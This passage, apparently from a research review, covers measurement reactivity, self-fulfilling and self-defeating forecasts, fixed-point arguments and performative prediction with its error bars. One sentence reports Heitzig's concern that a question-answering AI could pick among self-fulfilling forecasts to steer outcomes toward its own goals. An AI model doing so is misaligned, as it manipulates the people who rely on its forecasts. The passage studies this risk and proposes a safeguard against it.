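Separating the two types requires a second measurement that does not depend on the person's answers. In *Temporal Stability of Repeated Self-Reported vs Device-Measured Behavior*, Toledo, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 315 American adults wear a motion sensor on the thigh for a week and answer questions on a phone five times a day. They randomly assigned people to report on either the past two hours or the past five minutes. In the two-hour group, reported activity exceeded measured activity by 15.2 minutes per hour on the first day, 11.9 on the fourth and 13.6 on the seventh. Measured activity was fairly steady, so the reports alone would have suggested that people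 became less active during the first half of the week. The five-minute group overstated its activity more, by about 20 minutes per hour, but this error had no detectable trend, so it can do less harm in a study of change over time than the two-hour group's smaller, drifting error.

A steady sensor reading cannot show that the sensor had no effect, because people might have been more active all week than they would have been without it. Häusser, Janurek and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence of reactivity in accelerometry‐based measurement of physical activity and sleep*, came closer to comparing observed with unobserved behaviour by deceiving their participants. Students wore a red device for one week and a black one for another. They believed that one recorded physical activity and the other sleep, but each device recorded both. In the first experiment, 94 students averaged 179 minutes of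 moderate or vigorous activity a day when they thought the device was recording activity and 183 when they thought it was recording sleep. A second experiment, with 75 students, also found no difference in activity or sleep.

These null results are useful but limited. Judging by its figures, the first experiment could reliably detect an increase of about nine or ten minutes a day, but it could have missed a smaller one. The students also knew throughout that they were wearing a recording device, so the findings concern the effect of knowing what a device records and are weaker evidence about the effect of wearing one. Feedback may matter more. *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement*, a set of expert recommendations, includes among its strongest evidence the finding that people are more active when they wear pedometers, particularly ones that show them their step counts.

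### Effects that last, fade or grow

When taking part in one round of a survey changes what people do or say in later rounds, survey researchers call it panel conditioning. *The AUTNES Online Panel Study 2017–2024*, a description of an Austrian election survey, points out that practice can make respondents more familiar with the questions, but that they can also become careless. The interval between rounds seems to matter. *The Rutgers Omnibus Study*, a protocol for quarterly surveys about tobacco, says that conditioning is most likely when rounds are a month apart or less, and that the evidence on longer intervals is mixed.

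Some reactions fade quickly. Toledo and colleagues cite a ten-day study in which women at raised risk of heart disease took about 796 more steps on the first day than on later days. Other reactions begin only after the first measurement, as when an interview prompts someone to buy something. The timing of a reaction affects the pattern an analyst sees in the series.

Suppose a school's underlying pass rate never changes, but reactivity raises the recorded rate by up to 3 points. An analyst who fits a straight line to the results will find the following false trends.

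| Form of the reaction | False trend over 6 years, points per year | False trend over 20 years, points per year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points every year | 0 | 0 |
| 3 points in the first year only | −0.43 | −0.04 |
| 3 points in the first year, halving each year | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| None in the first year, 3 points in every later year | +0.43 | +0.04 |
| Growing steadily from 0 to 3 points | +0.60 | +0.16 |

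A constant reaction distorts the level but not the trend. The same brief reaction distorts the trend ten times as much in six years of data as in 20. Discarding the first year removes the problem if the reaction lasts only that long. If the reaction halves each year, the remaining five observations still show a false decline of 0.34 points a year. These false trends are hard to detect from the series itself. With random yearly variation of 3 points, the standard error of a six-year trend is about 0.7 points a year, larger than any of the false trends in the table.

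### Rankings and targets

People who answer a questionnaire usually have little to gain from a particular result, but institutions often have a lot to gain, and they have years to learn how a published measure works. *Rankings and Reactivity* (Espeland and Sauder, 2007) uses interviews with staff at American law schools to examine how schools responded to the annual *U.S. News & World Report* ranking. Schools shifted scholarship money towards applicants with high admission-test scores, because those scores counted in the ranking. Some admitted applicants with lower scores to part-time programmes, which the magazine left out of its calculation at the time. Some gave their own graduates temporary jobs, which raised the schools' employment rates.

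The ranking also used a survey of schools' reputations. Many of the academics and lawyers who answered it knew little about most of the schools and could fall back on the previous year's ranking. A school's position would then persist partly because the magazine had published it. Publication raises the autocorrelation of the ranks, which an analyst may mistake for persistence in the schools' quality. Interviews are good evidence of how schools responded, but they cannot show how much of the movement in the ranks came from these responses.

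One of two widely cited "laws" that generalise from cases like this comes from the British economist Charles Goodhart, who proposed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once authorities use it for control. Michelson notes that the idea came from economists who measured indicators to set monetary policy. Suppose that 20 of a school's 200 pupils are just short of the five good passes that count in a league table. If teachers concentrate on those 20 and half of them reach five passes, the pass rate rises by 5 percentage points, although the other 180 pupils have learned no more than before and may have learned less. The pass rate was a reasonable guide to what pupils knew before teachers tried to raise it, but it is now a worse one.

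At about the same time, the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued more broadly that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor. One of his examples was President Nixon's campaign against crime, during which police under-recorded offences or classified them as less serious, so recorded crime could fall without any change in crime itself. Teaching to a test, by contrast, changes how teachers teach, and may leave pupils worse educated while their marks improve.

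Neither law predicts how large the distortion will be, and publishing a target can also produce some of the intended improvement. Examination results in Wales fell after the school tables ended, which suggests that publication had made teachers work harder, coach more narrowly, or both. The results cannot show how much each contributed, because they are what the teachers were trying to raise.

### Looping effects

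The philosopher Ian Hacking described how people also react, more slowly, to being classified. In a looping effect, people learn how experts describe them and change in response, until the description no longer fits and experts have to revise it. Hacking's best-known example is multiple personality disorder. In the first modern cases, around 1970, patients typically had two or three personalities. By his account, the average had reached 17 within about a decade, and clinicians had come to expect patients to have many.

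A chart of diagnoses over those years would combine several changes. More people may have developed the symptoms, patients may have learned to describe their distress in the new terms, and clinicians may have looked harder for the condition or prompted patients to report it. Hacking's history makes a loop plausible but doesn't measure how much each change contributed. The loop also means that a case from 1970 and one from 1985 may be quite different conditions with the same label, so an analyst who extends the series to gain observations may be combining cases that aren't comparable.

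### How predictable the effects are

Randomised studies suggest that a single questionnaire or a brief period of observation produces an average change of one or two percentage points, or a few hundredths of a standard deviation. Larger changes seem most likely when a measurement draws attention to something people have neglected and can easily act on, gives them immediate feedback, or has a result on which money and reputation depend. People often change towards whatever they think is healthy or approved of, but the near-zero average changes in drinking and screening show that this is not a reliable rule.

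The size of the change in a new case is much harder to predict. Miles and colleagues attributed 54 per cent of the variation between their studies to real differences rather than chance, and 72 per cent among the registered studies. Berkhout and colleagues cite a review in which the estimated effects of observation on hand-washing by hospital staff ranged from −6.9 to 65.3 per cent. Newer work has not narrowed the range much. *The mere-measurement effect of patient-reported outcomes*, a systematic review, found changes in behaviour after people completed questionnaires, but few of the studies used the validated questionnaires that clinics give to patients.

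An analyst therefore cannot correct a series by subtracting the average effect. If the share of households with insurance rises by 5 percentage points between the first and second rounds of a survey, an average effect would explain less than half of the rise, but one as large as Treurniet found among Kenyan farmers would explain all of it. Without a comparable group that nobody interviewed in the first round, the analyst cannot tell from the two survey results which effect size is closer to the truth.

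## Can a published prediction about people still be correct?

Researchers can often keep a measurement private, but most forecasts are useful only if people act on them. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because people who believe a public forecast may act in ways that make it false. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, follows the dispute from Morgenstern to recent work in machine learning.

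In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described the opposite problem, the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a false belief leads people to act in ways that make it true. For example, depositors who wrongly think a bank is insolvent withdraw their money and ruin the bank. Merton was mainly concerned with social harm. He argued that white Americans denied black Americans a decent education because they thought them intellectually inferior, and that the poor schooling made them fall behind. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, suspects that this belief was more of an excuse for hatred and fear, in which case correcting it would not have improved the schools.

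In 1957 the philosopher Karl Popper gave the name "Oedipus effect" to "the influence of the prediction on the predicted event". He considered whether it threatened objective prediction about society, and with it the reliability of social science. *The Significance of Self-Fulfilling Science* (Lowe, 2018) quotes the passage and describes the debate that followed.

### What counts as a reflexive prediction

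In 1963, Roger Buck set four conditions for calling a prediction reflexive. First, it would have had a different truth value if its publication status had been different. Second, that status led people to hold beliefs that affected their actions. Third, those people believed the prediction and acted on it, or would have if they had heard it. Fourth, something about the publication or its effects was abnormal or unexpected. By the fourth condition, a ministry's yearly wheat forecast might not be reflexive once everyone expects growers to respond to it. Buck thought reflexive predictions raised no special difficulty for social science. In *Comments on Professor Roger Buck's Paper “Reflexive Predictions”*, Grünbaum (1963) accepted the distinction between normal and abnormal conditions and praised Buck's advice on avoiding spurious confirmation.

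Grünbaum and Buck disagreed about whether the problem is unique to people. In 1956 Grünbaum had described a computer that predicts a missile will miss its target and sends the missile new instructions that make it hit. He asked how this differed in principle from the wheat growers' response. Buck answered that the missile obeys orders and has no beliefs. Grünbaum replied that his example was aimed at Merton's account, not Buck's, and Buck concluded that they had been talking past each other. Harel agrees, because each man's definition had already determined his answer.

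Harel's definition requires agents with beliefs, but the prediction can come from any science. Decades ago, many zoologists expected the snow leopard to die out soon. Governments and conservation groups acted on the warning, and in 2017 the species came off the endangered list. Grünbaum's missile is as troublesome as Buck's farmers for someone analysing a data series, because the forecast changes the later data in both cases.

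Other philosophers tried to define the effect without mentioning people. George Romanos proposed in 1973 that a prediction is reflexive if the way someone formulates and spreads it helps to make it true or false. Mary Vetterling largely agreed in 1976 but kept only the spreading in her definition. Harel objects that this includes too much, such as the newspaper reports mentioned earlier, which made a prediction come true without any editor acting on a belief in it.

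Kopec (2011) argues in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions* that Romanos's definition is too narrow because it requires publication to be sufficient for the result. Suppose Smith leads Jones by nine votes and ten undecided voters will each toss a coin to decide. Smith's chance of winning is above 99.9 per cent. A broadcast prediction that Jones will win then brings out 18 more Jones voters, which raises Jones's chance to above 99.9 per cent. The broadcast still does not guarantee the result, so Kopec calls a prediction weakly reflexive if publishing it changes the probability of the predicted event.

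Checking only whether a theory changes the chance that its prediction is exactly right can miss a large effect on behaviour. Lowe discusses experiments in which most people gave 40 to 60 per cent of their resources to a common fund, while graduate students of economics gave about 20 per cent. The theory under test predicted zero. If studying economics made the students less generous, the theory moved their behaviour much closer to its prediction, but that check would hardly show it. Some studies suggest instead that less generous people choose economics.

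Harel tries to avoid guessing what would have happened without publication. He calls a theory self-defeating if its predictions were true in one period but false in a later one, when people believed them, and if people's reaction was enough to make the later predictions false. A researcher can compare the two periods, but judging whether the reaction was enough still requires guessing what would have happened without publication, because bad weather could also have ended a run of correct wheat forecasts.

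### The fixed-point theorem

*The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) shows that, under the conditions below, a public forecast can be correct even when people react to it, contrary to the claim that this is impossible. Let p be the published forecast and R(p) the outcome after people react to it, so the forecast is correct if R(p) = p. Suppose that the outcome always lies between a lower limit k and an upper limit K, and that R is continuous, so a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Then the gap R(p) − p is zero or above when the forecast is k, and zero or below when it is K. Because the gap changes continuously, it must be zero for at least one forecast from k to K, and that forecast is correct.

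A published poll may attract voters to the leader or to the underdog. In 1954 Herbert Simon used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to show that a correct published prediction can still exist. A candidate's share of the vote must lie between 0 and 100 per cent, so if it responds continuously to the published prediction, at least one prediction would come true if published. The theorem also extends this argument to several variables at once.

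A published forecast can still be correct if it predicts the outcome that its own publication brings about. Such a forecast is called a stable point. In the wheat market, for example, growers who expect a high price plant more, which lowers the price they receive. If they expect p dollars a tonne, the price might turn out to be R(p) = 110 − 0.5p. Without a forecast they expect 100, so the price will be 60. An economist who works this out and tells nobody will be right. If she publishes 60, growers plant less and the price is 80. If she foresees this and publishes 80, the price is 70. The price matches her published forecast only when p = 110 − 0.5p, which gives p = 110/1.5, or about 73.3.

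The economist could also approach 73.3 by trial and error, each season publishing the price that followed her last forecast. Her forecasts would run 60, 80, 70, 75, 72.5, each on the opposite side of 73.3 from the one before and half as far away, because the slope of R is −0.5. If growers reacted more strongly, with R(p) = 183.3 − 1.5p, the stable point would be the same, but each forecast would be one and a half times as far from it as the one before. Starting from 60, the next forecasts would be 93.3, 43.3 and 118.3. Trial and error fails whenever the slope is steeper than −1, although the theorem still guarantees that a correct forecast exists. A developer who repeatedly retrains a model on data that its predictions have changed faces the same problem.

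### What the forecaster has to know

An economist who knows R can calculate the stable point without any trials. In the example, an expected price of 100 dollars led to an actual price of 60, and an expected price of 60 led to 80. Those two seasons are enough to find R if it is a straight line and nothing else affects the price. If the weather also moves the price, with a standard deviation of 5 dollars, the estimate of the stable point has a standard error of about 2.5 dollars. That is a good result for two observations, but it relies on growers believing the forecast completely and reacting the same way each time.

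Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the correct forecast depends on how much people believe it. If growers expect a price halfway between the published figure and the 100 they would have expected anyway, the correct forecast is 68, and publishing 73.3 leads to a price of 66.7. A miss may also make growers trust the next forecast less, which changes the correct forecast again. Palacio-Vera concludes that a correct forecast may exist even if forecasters can never find it. He also cites a 1964 study by Rothschild, who added public forecasts to a dynamic model of a farm market and found that imperfect ones kept the price from ever settling at equilibrium.

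The assumptions may fail in less obvious ways when the forecast gives probabilities. Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved model economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg later wrote cautiously in *Predictability and Reflexivity* (1986) that "conceptually" at least one correct prediction exists in most self-defeating cases.

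Whether a published prediction can be correct depends largely on whether people want to do what others do. Palacio-Vera calls people "hermits" if they do the opposite of what they expect from others, as drivers do when they avoid a busy road. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, as depositors do in a bank run. In his model, if nearly everyone is a tracker and believes the forecaster, a public forecast can be correct even where no private one could be, because the announcement gives people an outcome to coordinate on.

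When people react to a forecast, several different forecasts may each be correct. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks how likely her company is to succeed, when investors will read the answer too. An answer of 10 per cent would prove correct, and so would 80 or 90 per cent. A forecaster who picks one of these answers therefore also chooses how likely the company is to succeed. Heitzig is writing about AI systems built only to answer questions, and worries that such a system could learn to make this choice to serve its own goals. He proposes that it instead report the smallest set of probabilities that stays correct whichever part of it readers adopt. This removes the choice, but the system has to know how people would respond to every possible set, which is even more than Grunberg and Modigliani required.

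### Reactions that leave no correct forecast

Harel divides self-defeating reactions into weak, strong and vicious ones. In a weak reaction, such as that of Buck's wheat growers, people react predictably and are not trying to prove the forecaster wrong. The theorem covers only continuous weak reactions, and Harel cites critics who think that reactions are often not continuous. In a town with ten voters, for example, a candidate's share can only be a multiple of 10 per cent. Shops charge $39.99 because they believe that demand drops suddenly at $40.

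The objection about voters is weaker than it seems. If changing the forecast by one vote never changes the result by more than one vote, some forecast is always correct to within one vote. That error is large in a town of ten but negligible in a national election. Continuity fails more seriously when many people switch at the same threshold, or when one powerful decision-maker does.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a stylised example from the COVID-19 pandemic. Infections always surge without social distancing and never surge with it, and the government imposes distancing only if the published probability of a surge is above 50 per cent. No published probability is correct, because the true probability of a surge is zero after any forecast above 50 per cent and 100 per cent after any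 other forecast.

Perdomo shows that a forecaster can get around such jumps by choosing forecasts partly at random. In the COVID-19 example, she could announce 50 per cent and 51 per cent equally often. The surge would follow every announcement of 50 and none of 51, so it would occur about as often as her forecasts suggest. Perdomo proves that forecasts can match outcomes on average in this way for any response, however abrupt, as long as outcomes stay within known limits. But he also shows that such forecasts may explain none of the variation in outcomes, so a government that hears "about 50 per cent" every time learns very little from them.

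The method also needs far more data than a short series provides. For outcomes between 0 and 1, Perdomo's formula guarantees with 95 per cent confidence that the average forecast is within about 7.9/√n of the average outcome after n rounds. With 20 rounds the limit is 1.8, which guarantees nothing because the error cannot exceed 1. Reducing the limit to 0.1 takes about 6,300 rounds. These are worst-case limits, so a forecaster might do much better in practice, but she could not be sure of that from 20 rounds.

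In Harel's strong case, the reaction is unpredictable because it involves an invention. A physicist correctly calculates that an asteroid will hit the Earth in 100 days and that no existing technology can stop it, and the announcement drives an engineer to create one that can. The forecaster cannot write down R at all. Harel admits that inventions also cause forecasts that nobody has read to fail, so publication only makes this kind of failure more likely.

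A reaction is vicious if people want the forecast to be wrong. Someone who controls the outcome can make it differ from any number the forecaster publishes. Grunberg and Modigliani compared this to a game of matching coins in which one player has to show a coin first, but they thought it had little practical importance. Harel disagrees. He imagines wheat growers who deliberately produce less than a government economist predicted, to discredit the economist and get a controlled price raised. He suggests firms facing price caps sometimes do the same, though he grants that this is hard to verify because they would hide it. A cap below the market price tends to cause shortages anyway, so his evidence for deliberate falsification is weak.

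### Why a fulfilled forecast is weak evidence

Kopec describes an economist whose worthless theory predicts that a sound bank will fail. She publishes the prediction, the customers panic, and the bank fails. Its failure is no evidence for her theory, because publishing the prediction would have ruined the bank whether or not the theory was true.

Biggs sets two conditions for a self-fulfilling prophecy. First, someone believes that a thing has some property, acts on that belief, and thereby gives the thing that property. Second, at least some of those involved misunderstand this sequence and think the belief merely reflected how things already were. A teacher who expects a pupil to do well may give her harder work and more encouragement, and then take her good marks as proof of talent. The marks would look the same if the talent had been there all along. Telling the two cases apart requires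 knowing how the pupil would have done if the teacher had expected less, which nobody observed.

When publishing a prediction changes the probability of an outcome without guaranteeing it, the effect on the evidence depends on the details. Statisticians measure evidence with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. In Kopec's example, three voters, A, B and C, toss coins to choose between candidates X and Y. An analyst hypothesizes that A will vote for X and therefore predicts that X will win.

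| Effect of announcing that X will win | Chance that X wins if A votes for X | Chance that X wins if A votes for Y | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No announcement | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3 |
| B votes for X | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| B and C vote for X, but only if A votes for Y | 3/4 | 1 | 3/4 |
| B and C vote for X, but only if A does | 1 | 1/4 | 4 |

Suppose the analyst first thought the hypothesis as likely as not. A win for X should raise her confidence to 75 per cent if the prediction was not announced. If it was announced, the correct figure is 67, 43 or 80 per cent, depending on how B and C react. She must know their reaction to tell whether the fulfilled prediction supports her hypothesis or counts against it. Failed predictions are just as ambiguous. The snow leopard's survival, for example, does not show that the zoologists were wrong about what would have happened without conservation.

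A long run of correct forecasts does not show that the forecaster understands the market. If the wheat economist publishes 73.3 every year, the price will be 73.3 every year, apart from the effects of weather. Someone who thought the price was always about 73.3, whatever growers expected, would predict the same results. Only a different forecast could show which of them understood the market. *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction* (King and Mertens, 2023) makes a related point about forecasts that guide decisions. Forecasters usually discover their mistakes when their predictions fail, and a self-fulfilling forecast removes that signal. If a computer system predicts a high crime rate in a district and the police send more patrols there, they will record more crime. The prediction comes true even if people in the district commit no more offences than before.

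Experiments can separate the two explanations by changing beliefs at random. King and Mertens describe a 1968 study in which Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson told teachers that certain pupils were about to make remarkable progress. The researchers had picked those pupils, about a fifth of the school, at random. Eight months later, the pupils had gained more on an IQ test than their classmates, although later reviewers warned against overstating the effect. Biggs notes that teachers may have become suspicious of such lists after newspapers reported the study, so such experiments give a lower bound on the effect of belief. A forecaster with one national series usually cannot run such a test because everyone hears the same forecast.

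### Forecasts conditional on the response

A forecaster could try to avoid the problem by predicting what would happen if nobody read the forecast. For wheat, that forecast is 60. Heitzig objects that anyone reading it knows its assumption is false, so it doesn't describe the reader's actual situation.

Boeken and colleagues propose forecasting the outcome separately for each possible response. In their COVID-19 example, the forecaster says that there will be a surge without distancing and none with it. Both statements are correct whatever the government decides, although no single probability of a surge was. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does the same when it projects future temperatures for different emissions paths. In the wheat market, suppose growers plant 1,000 hectares for every dollar of the price they expect. The economist can publish a price of 80 if they plant 60,000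 hectares and 60 if they plant 100,000, and their reaction to the forecast cannot make her wrong.

A conditional forecast can stay correct after publication if it affects the outcome only through the response it is conditional on, and if nothing else influences both the response and the outcome. Boeken and colleagues prove that when these conditions fail, knowing only which variables affect which others cannot guarantee that a correct conditional forecast exists. The conditions are hard to meet. If merchants also read the wheat forecast and store grain, the price changes even when the planted area does not. If growers also watch for signs of drought, a small planted area after a forecast of high prices suggests that a drought is coming, while the same area after a forecast of low prices does not. The correct price for that area then depends on what the economist published. Conditional forecasts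 also assume that the link between planting and price survives changes in policy, which the economist Robert Lucas disputed in 1976.

Rewarding forecasters for accuracy can encourage them to lie, because only the forecast for the chosen policy is ever tested. Suppose one policy carries a 40 per cent risk of a surge, another makes a surge certain, and the government will choose whichever has the lower forecast. An honest forecaster gets the better policy adopted, but her expected squared error is 0.24 because the outcome is uncertain. If she instead forecasts 100 per cent for the better policy and 99 for the worse one, the government adopts the worse one, the surge comes, and her squared error is 0.0001. Her false forecast for the better policy is never tested. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules, which reward honesty when forecasts do not affect outcomes, generally fail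 to do so in this setting. One of their remedies ties the forecaster's reward to how good the outcome is for the decision maker.

A conditional forecast also leaves part of the reader's question open. A baker who needs to know next year's price of wheat learns only how it depends on planting, and still has to guess how much growers will plant. In a short series, dividing the data by condition leaves few observations for each forecast. If growers planted a small area in only four of the last 20 seasons, the forecast for a small area is based on four prices.

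## What happens to error bars when estimates change the next data?

Suppose the wheat economist publishes the latest price as her forecast each season, and a drought raises this year's price by 8 dollars. Her next forecast will be 8 dollars higher, so growers will plant more, and next year's price will be 4 dollars lower than it would have been. The drought still affects her data after it has ended. A textbook interval around the latest price accounts for the latest weather but not for how earlier weather affected that price through her forecasts.

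When estimates change the next data, machine-learning researchers call it performative prediction, a term Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues introduced in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Most of the early work was about whether the estimates settle down when they are repeatedly revised. More recent work is about how uncertain the estimates are during those revisions.

### From one estimate to the next

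A bank goes through the same cycle when it uses past loans to estimate how likely applicants are to default. It sets interest rates based on the estimate. Some borrowers then default because a higher rate is hard to pay, and others rearrange their finances to look safer. The bank fits its model again using the new repayment records. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of 84 works, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) point out that the records can also change because they include only the loans the bank approved. This can happen even if no borrower behaves differently.

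Perdomo and colleagues describe the cycle with a distribution map, D(θ). The estimate in use is θ, which may be one number or all of a model's coefficients, and D(θ) is the distribution of the data that would arise if people used θ. In the wheat market, θ is the forecast p, and D(p) is the distribution of the resulting prices, which average 110 − 0.5p and vary with the weather. A loss function, such as squared error, measures how badly an estimate fits an observation.

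An estimate is a stable point if it has the lowest average loss of any estimate on the data that result from its use. Refitting the model to those data then returns the same estimate. The optimal point is the estimate with the lowest average loss when each estimate is scored on the data its own use would produce.

The stable forecast can differ from the one with the lowest average squared error. In a version of the paper's coin example, the chance of heads is 60 per cent when the forecast is 50 per cent, and it rises by 2 points for every 10 points added to the forecast. A forecast of 62.5 per cent is stable, because it makes the chance exactly 62.5 per cent. A forecast of 66.7 per cent is wrong, because it makes the chance 63.3 per cent. But its average squared error is slightly lower (0.2333 against 0.2344), because it moves the coin further from even odds and so makes the result easier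 to predict. In the wheat market the two forecasts are the same, because the weather adds the same scatter whatever the economist publishes.

The stable point is usually easier to find than the optimal one. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, explain that an analyst can check whether an estimate is stable from the data it produces. To check whether it is optimal, she would also need to know what data every other estimate would have produced. They also point out that both definitions assume people have no memory and react to each new model as if it were the first. Growers who trust this year's forecast less because they lost money on last year's would violate this assumption.

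### When repeated revision settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that refitting converges to a single stable point if ε < γ/β. The sensitivity ε is the most that the data distribution can move per unit change in the estimate, measured by the average distance that probability has to travel to turn the old distribution into the new one. The curvature γ measures how firmly the data determine the best estimate, and β is the most that the slope of the loss can change per unit change in the data or the estimate. Each refit multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ.

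For an average fitted by least squares, β equals γ, so the condition is that ε is below 1. This agrees with the wheat example, where trial and error worked with a slope of −0.5 and failed with −1.5. Convergence can also be too slow to help. If each refit removes a tenth of the remaining distance, it takes 22 rounds to cut the original distance to a tenth, more than many social series contain.

Without the condition, refitting can go on forever. One of the paper's examples has the same kind of jump as the COVID-19 example. The outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least ½ and 1 otherwise, so an analyst who keeps refitting alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0. The optimal forecast is ½, although it always misses by ½.

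### How one round's error enters the next

With finite samples, the estimates cannot settle exactly on the stable point. Perdomo and colleagues showed that the estimates end up close to it if each round's sample is large enough, but the guaranteed bound on their error shrinks slowly as samples grow. With four measured variables, halving that bound takes about 16 times as much data.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, derived the approximate distribution of the error in each round, which makes ordinary-looking confidence intervals possible. Halving their width takes only four times as much data. In a longer paper with the same main title, Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026) write the result as a rule that carries the variance from one round to the next:

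V(t+1) = G V(t) Gᵀ + Σ

V(t) is the variance of the estimate after t rounds, and Σ is the sampling variance that a new round adds. The feedback matrix G describes how much a small change in the current estimate would change the next one. Gᵀ is G with its rows and columns swapped.

With a single unknown quantity, G is a number, g. The error in the next estimate is g times the present error plus a new, independent sampling error. The variances therefore add, and V(t+1) = g²V(t) + Σ. The analyst chose the starting value, so V(0) is zero. The variance is Σ after one round, Σ(1 + g²) after two, and Σ(1 + g² + g⁴) after three. If g lies between −1 and 1, the variance approaches Σ/(1 − g²).

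An analyst who treats each round as a fresh sample uses Σ alone, so her interval is only √(1 − g²) times as wide as it should be. The table gives the long-run consequences.

| Size of g | Long-run variance, as a multiple of Σ | Coverage of a nominal 95% interval based on Σ | Rounds needed to cut the distance from the stable point to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.10 | 94% | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 91% | 4 |
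| 0.8 | 2.78 | 76% | 11 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 61% | 22 |

Weak feedback does little harm because its effect depends on the square of g. When feedback is strong, coverage drops quickly. At g = 0.8, it falls from 95 per cent in the first round to 87 in the second and 83 in the third. For the wheat economist, g is −0.5 and the weather causes variation with a standard deviation of 5 dollars, so an interval of ± 9.8 dollars around her latest forecast should be ± 11.3 dollars.

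Forecasters can pass errors to one another. If one bank tightens its lending, the applicants it turns away go to other banks and change those banks' data. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (Zhang, Hou and Zhang, 2026) extends the analysis to this case and also finds that variance accumulates from all earlier rounds. Suppose an error at either of two banks moves both banks' next estimates by 0.45 times its size. Each bank's long-run variance is then 3.1Σ. A bank that corrected only for its own feedback would calculate 1.25Σ, and its 95 per cent interval would contain the stable point about 79 per cent of the time.

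### Simulated lenders, schools and language models

Gao and colleagues tested their intervals on a simulated loan market. In this market, higher predicted risk raises interest rates, which drives away safer borrowers and leaves a riskier pool. The prediction is therefore partly self-fulfilling, although a borrower with a given risk score is as likely to default as before. They ran the simulation 10,000 times each with mild and strong feedback, and compared three kinds of interval: one from a single fit to the first round's data, one from repeated refitting that used only the latest round's sampling error, and one that added the inherited error.

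They did the same in two more realistic settings. One used data from a study of a programme that encourages pupils to see ability as something they can develop, and a model that directed support towards pupils it predicted would do badly. The other used a small language model that could answer questions in a fast or a slow mode. For each of five attempts at a question, a router chose a mode at random, with probabilities that depended on its current estimate. It then updated that estimate according to which mode had produced the best answer.

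| Simulation | Strength of feedback | Single-fit interval contains the stable point | Latest-round interval contains the current target | Interval with inherited error contains the current target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, mild feedback | 0.008 | 81.98% | 94.78% | 94.78% |
| Loans, strong feedback | 0.57 | 4.43% | 88.77% | 94.67% |
| Support for pupils | 0.13 | 80.35% | 94.82% | 95.05% |
| Language-model routing | 0.07 | 84.86% | 94.71% | 94.74% |

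The single-fit interval covered the stable point only 4.43 per cent of the time because it estimated a different quantity, the best estimate for the data that the starting model produced. It covered that quantity 95.04 per cent of the time, but it was usually too narrow to reach the stable point as well. The latest-round interval was centred correctly, but it covered the stable point only 88.77 per cent of the time because it left out inherited error and was therefore too narrow. The one-dimensional formula predicts coverage of about 89 per cent at g = 0.57, very close to the simulation result.

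With mild feedback, the correction for inherited error hardly mattered, but the single fit still missed the stable point too often. It misses more often as samples grow, because the interval shrinks while the distance between the single fit's target and the stable point stays the same. In the mild loan market, 2,000 borrowers gave 82 per cent coverage. By the same arithmetic, 20,000 borrowers would give about 9 per cent and 200 borrowers about 94 per cent. With a small sample, the interval may therefore be wide enough to include the stable point, but the analyst then learns little about where that point is.

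Intervals for the stable point must also be widened, because after a limited number of rounds the target is still some distance from that point. Gao and colleagues calculate the greatest distance that could remain and add it to each side of the interval. In the strong-feedback market, the added width took 20 rounds to become negligible. Calculating it also required knowing a good deal about how borrowers respond. The general formula used for the mild market would give a convergence factor of about 15 for the strong one, which is too large to guarantee convergence. They had to study the simulated market directly to show that the factor was at most 0.63. A real bank could not study its borrowers' response in this way.

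### What the correction needs

The theory of Gao and colleagues holds the number of rounds fixed and lets the sample in each round grow. It therefore suits a lender that revises its model five times and sees thousands of loans each time. Their simulations used 2,000 or 10,000 labelled observations per round.

Those observations must also be independent, given the estimate in use. A national series can fail this requirement even if it covers many people. The wheat economist could survey ten thousand farms, but if they all sell in the same market after the same drought, she gets roughly one observation of the price per round.

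The analyst also has to know g. Past rounds may reveal little about it, because large samples keep the estimates close to the stable point, so people have little change to react to. Gao and colleagues therefore deliberately use slightly different values alongside the main estimate and compare the resulting data. Li and colleagues suggest charging slightly different prices in different local markets.

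Estimating g from small variations in the forecast takes many observations. Suppose the wheat economist could publish different forecasts in separate local markets, each with its own weather and a standard deviation of 5 dollars. To estimate g with a standard error of 0.1, she would need about 1,250 markets in each group if the forecasts were 2 dollars apart, but only 50 if they were 10 dollars apart. However, the larger difference may give the wrong slope if the response is curved, and it misleads more growers. In either case, merchants who move grain between markets would spoil the comparison.

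In each round of the strong-feedback simulation, Gao and colleagues drew 100,000 extra observations at the current estimate and 100,000 at a slightly different one. With only 1,000 of each, coverage of the current target was still 94.49 per cent, provided they gave the method the correct form of the response. With a general-purpose curve instead, coverage stayed between 93.2 and 93.7 per cent, and more data did not improve it. Even a rough estimate of the feedback gave much better coverage than ignoring it, which gave 88.77 per cent. In the school and language-model simulations, the researchers had written the rule for how predictions changed the data, so they had less to estimate.

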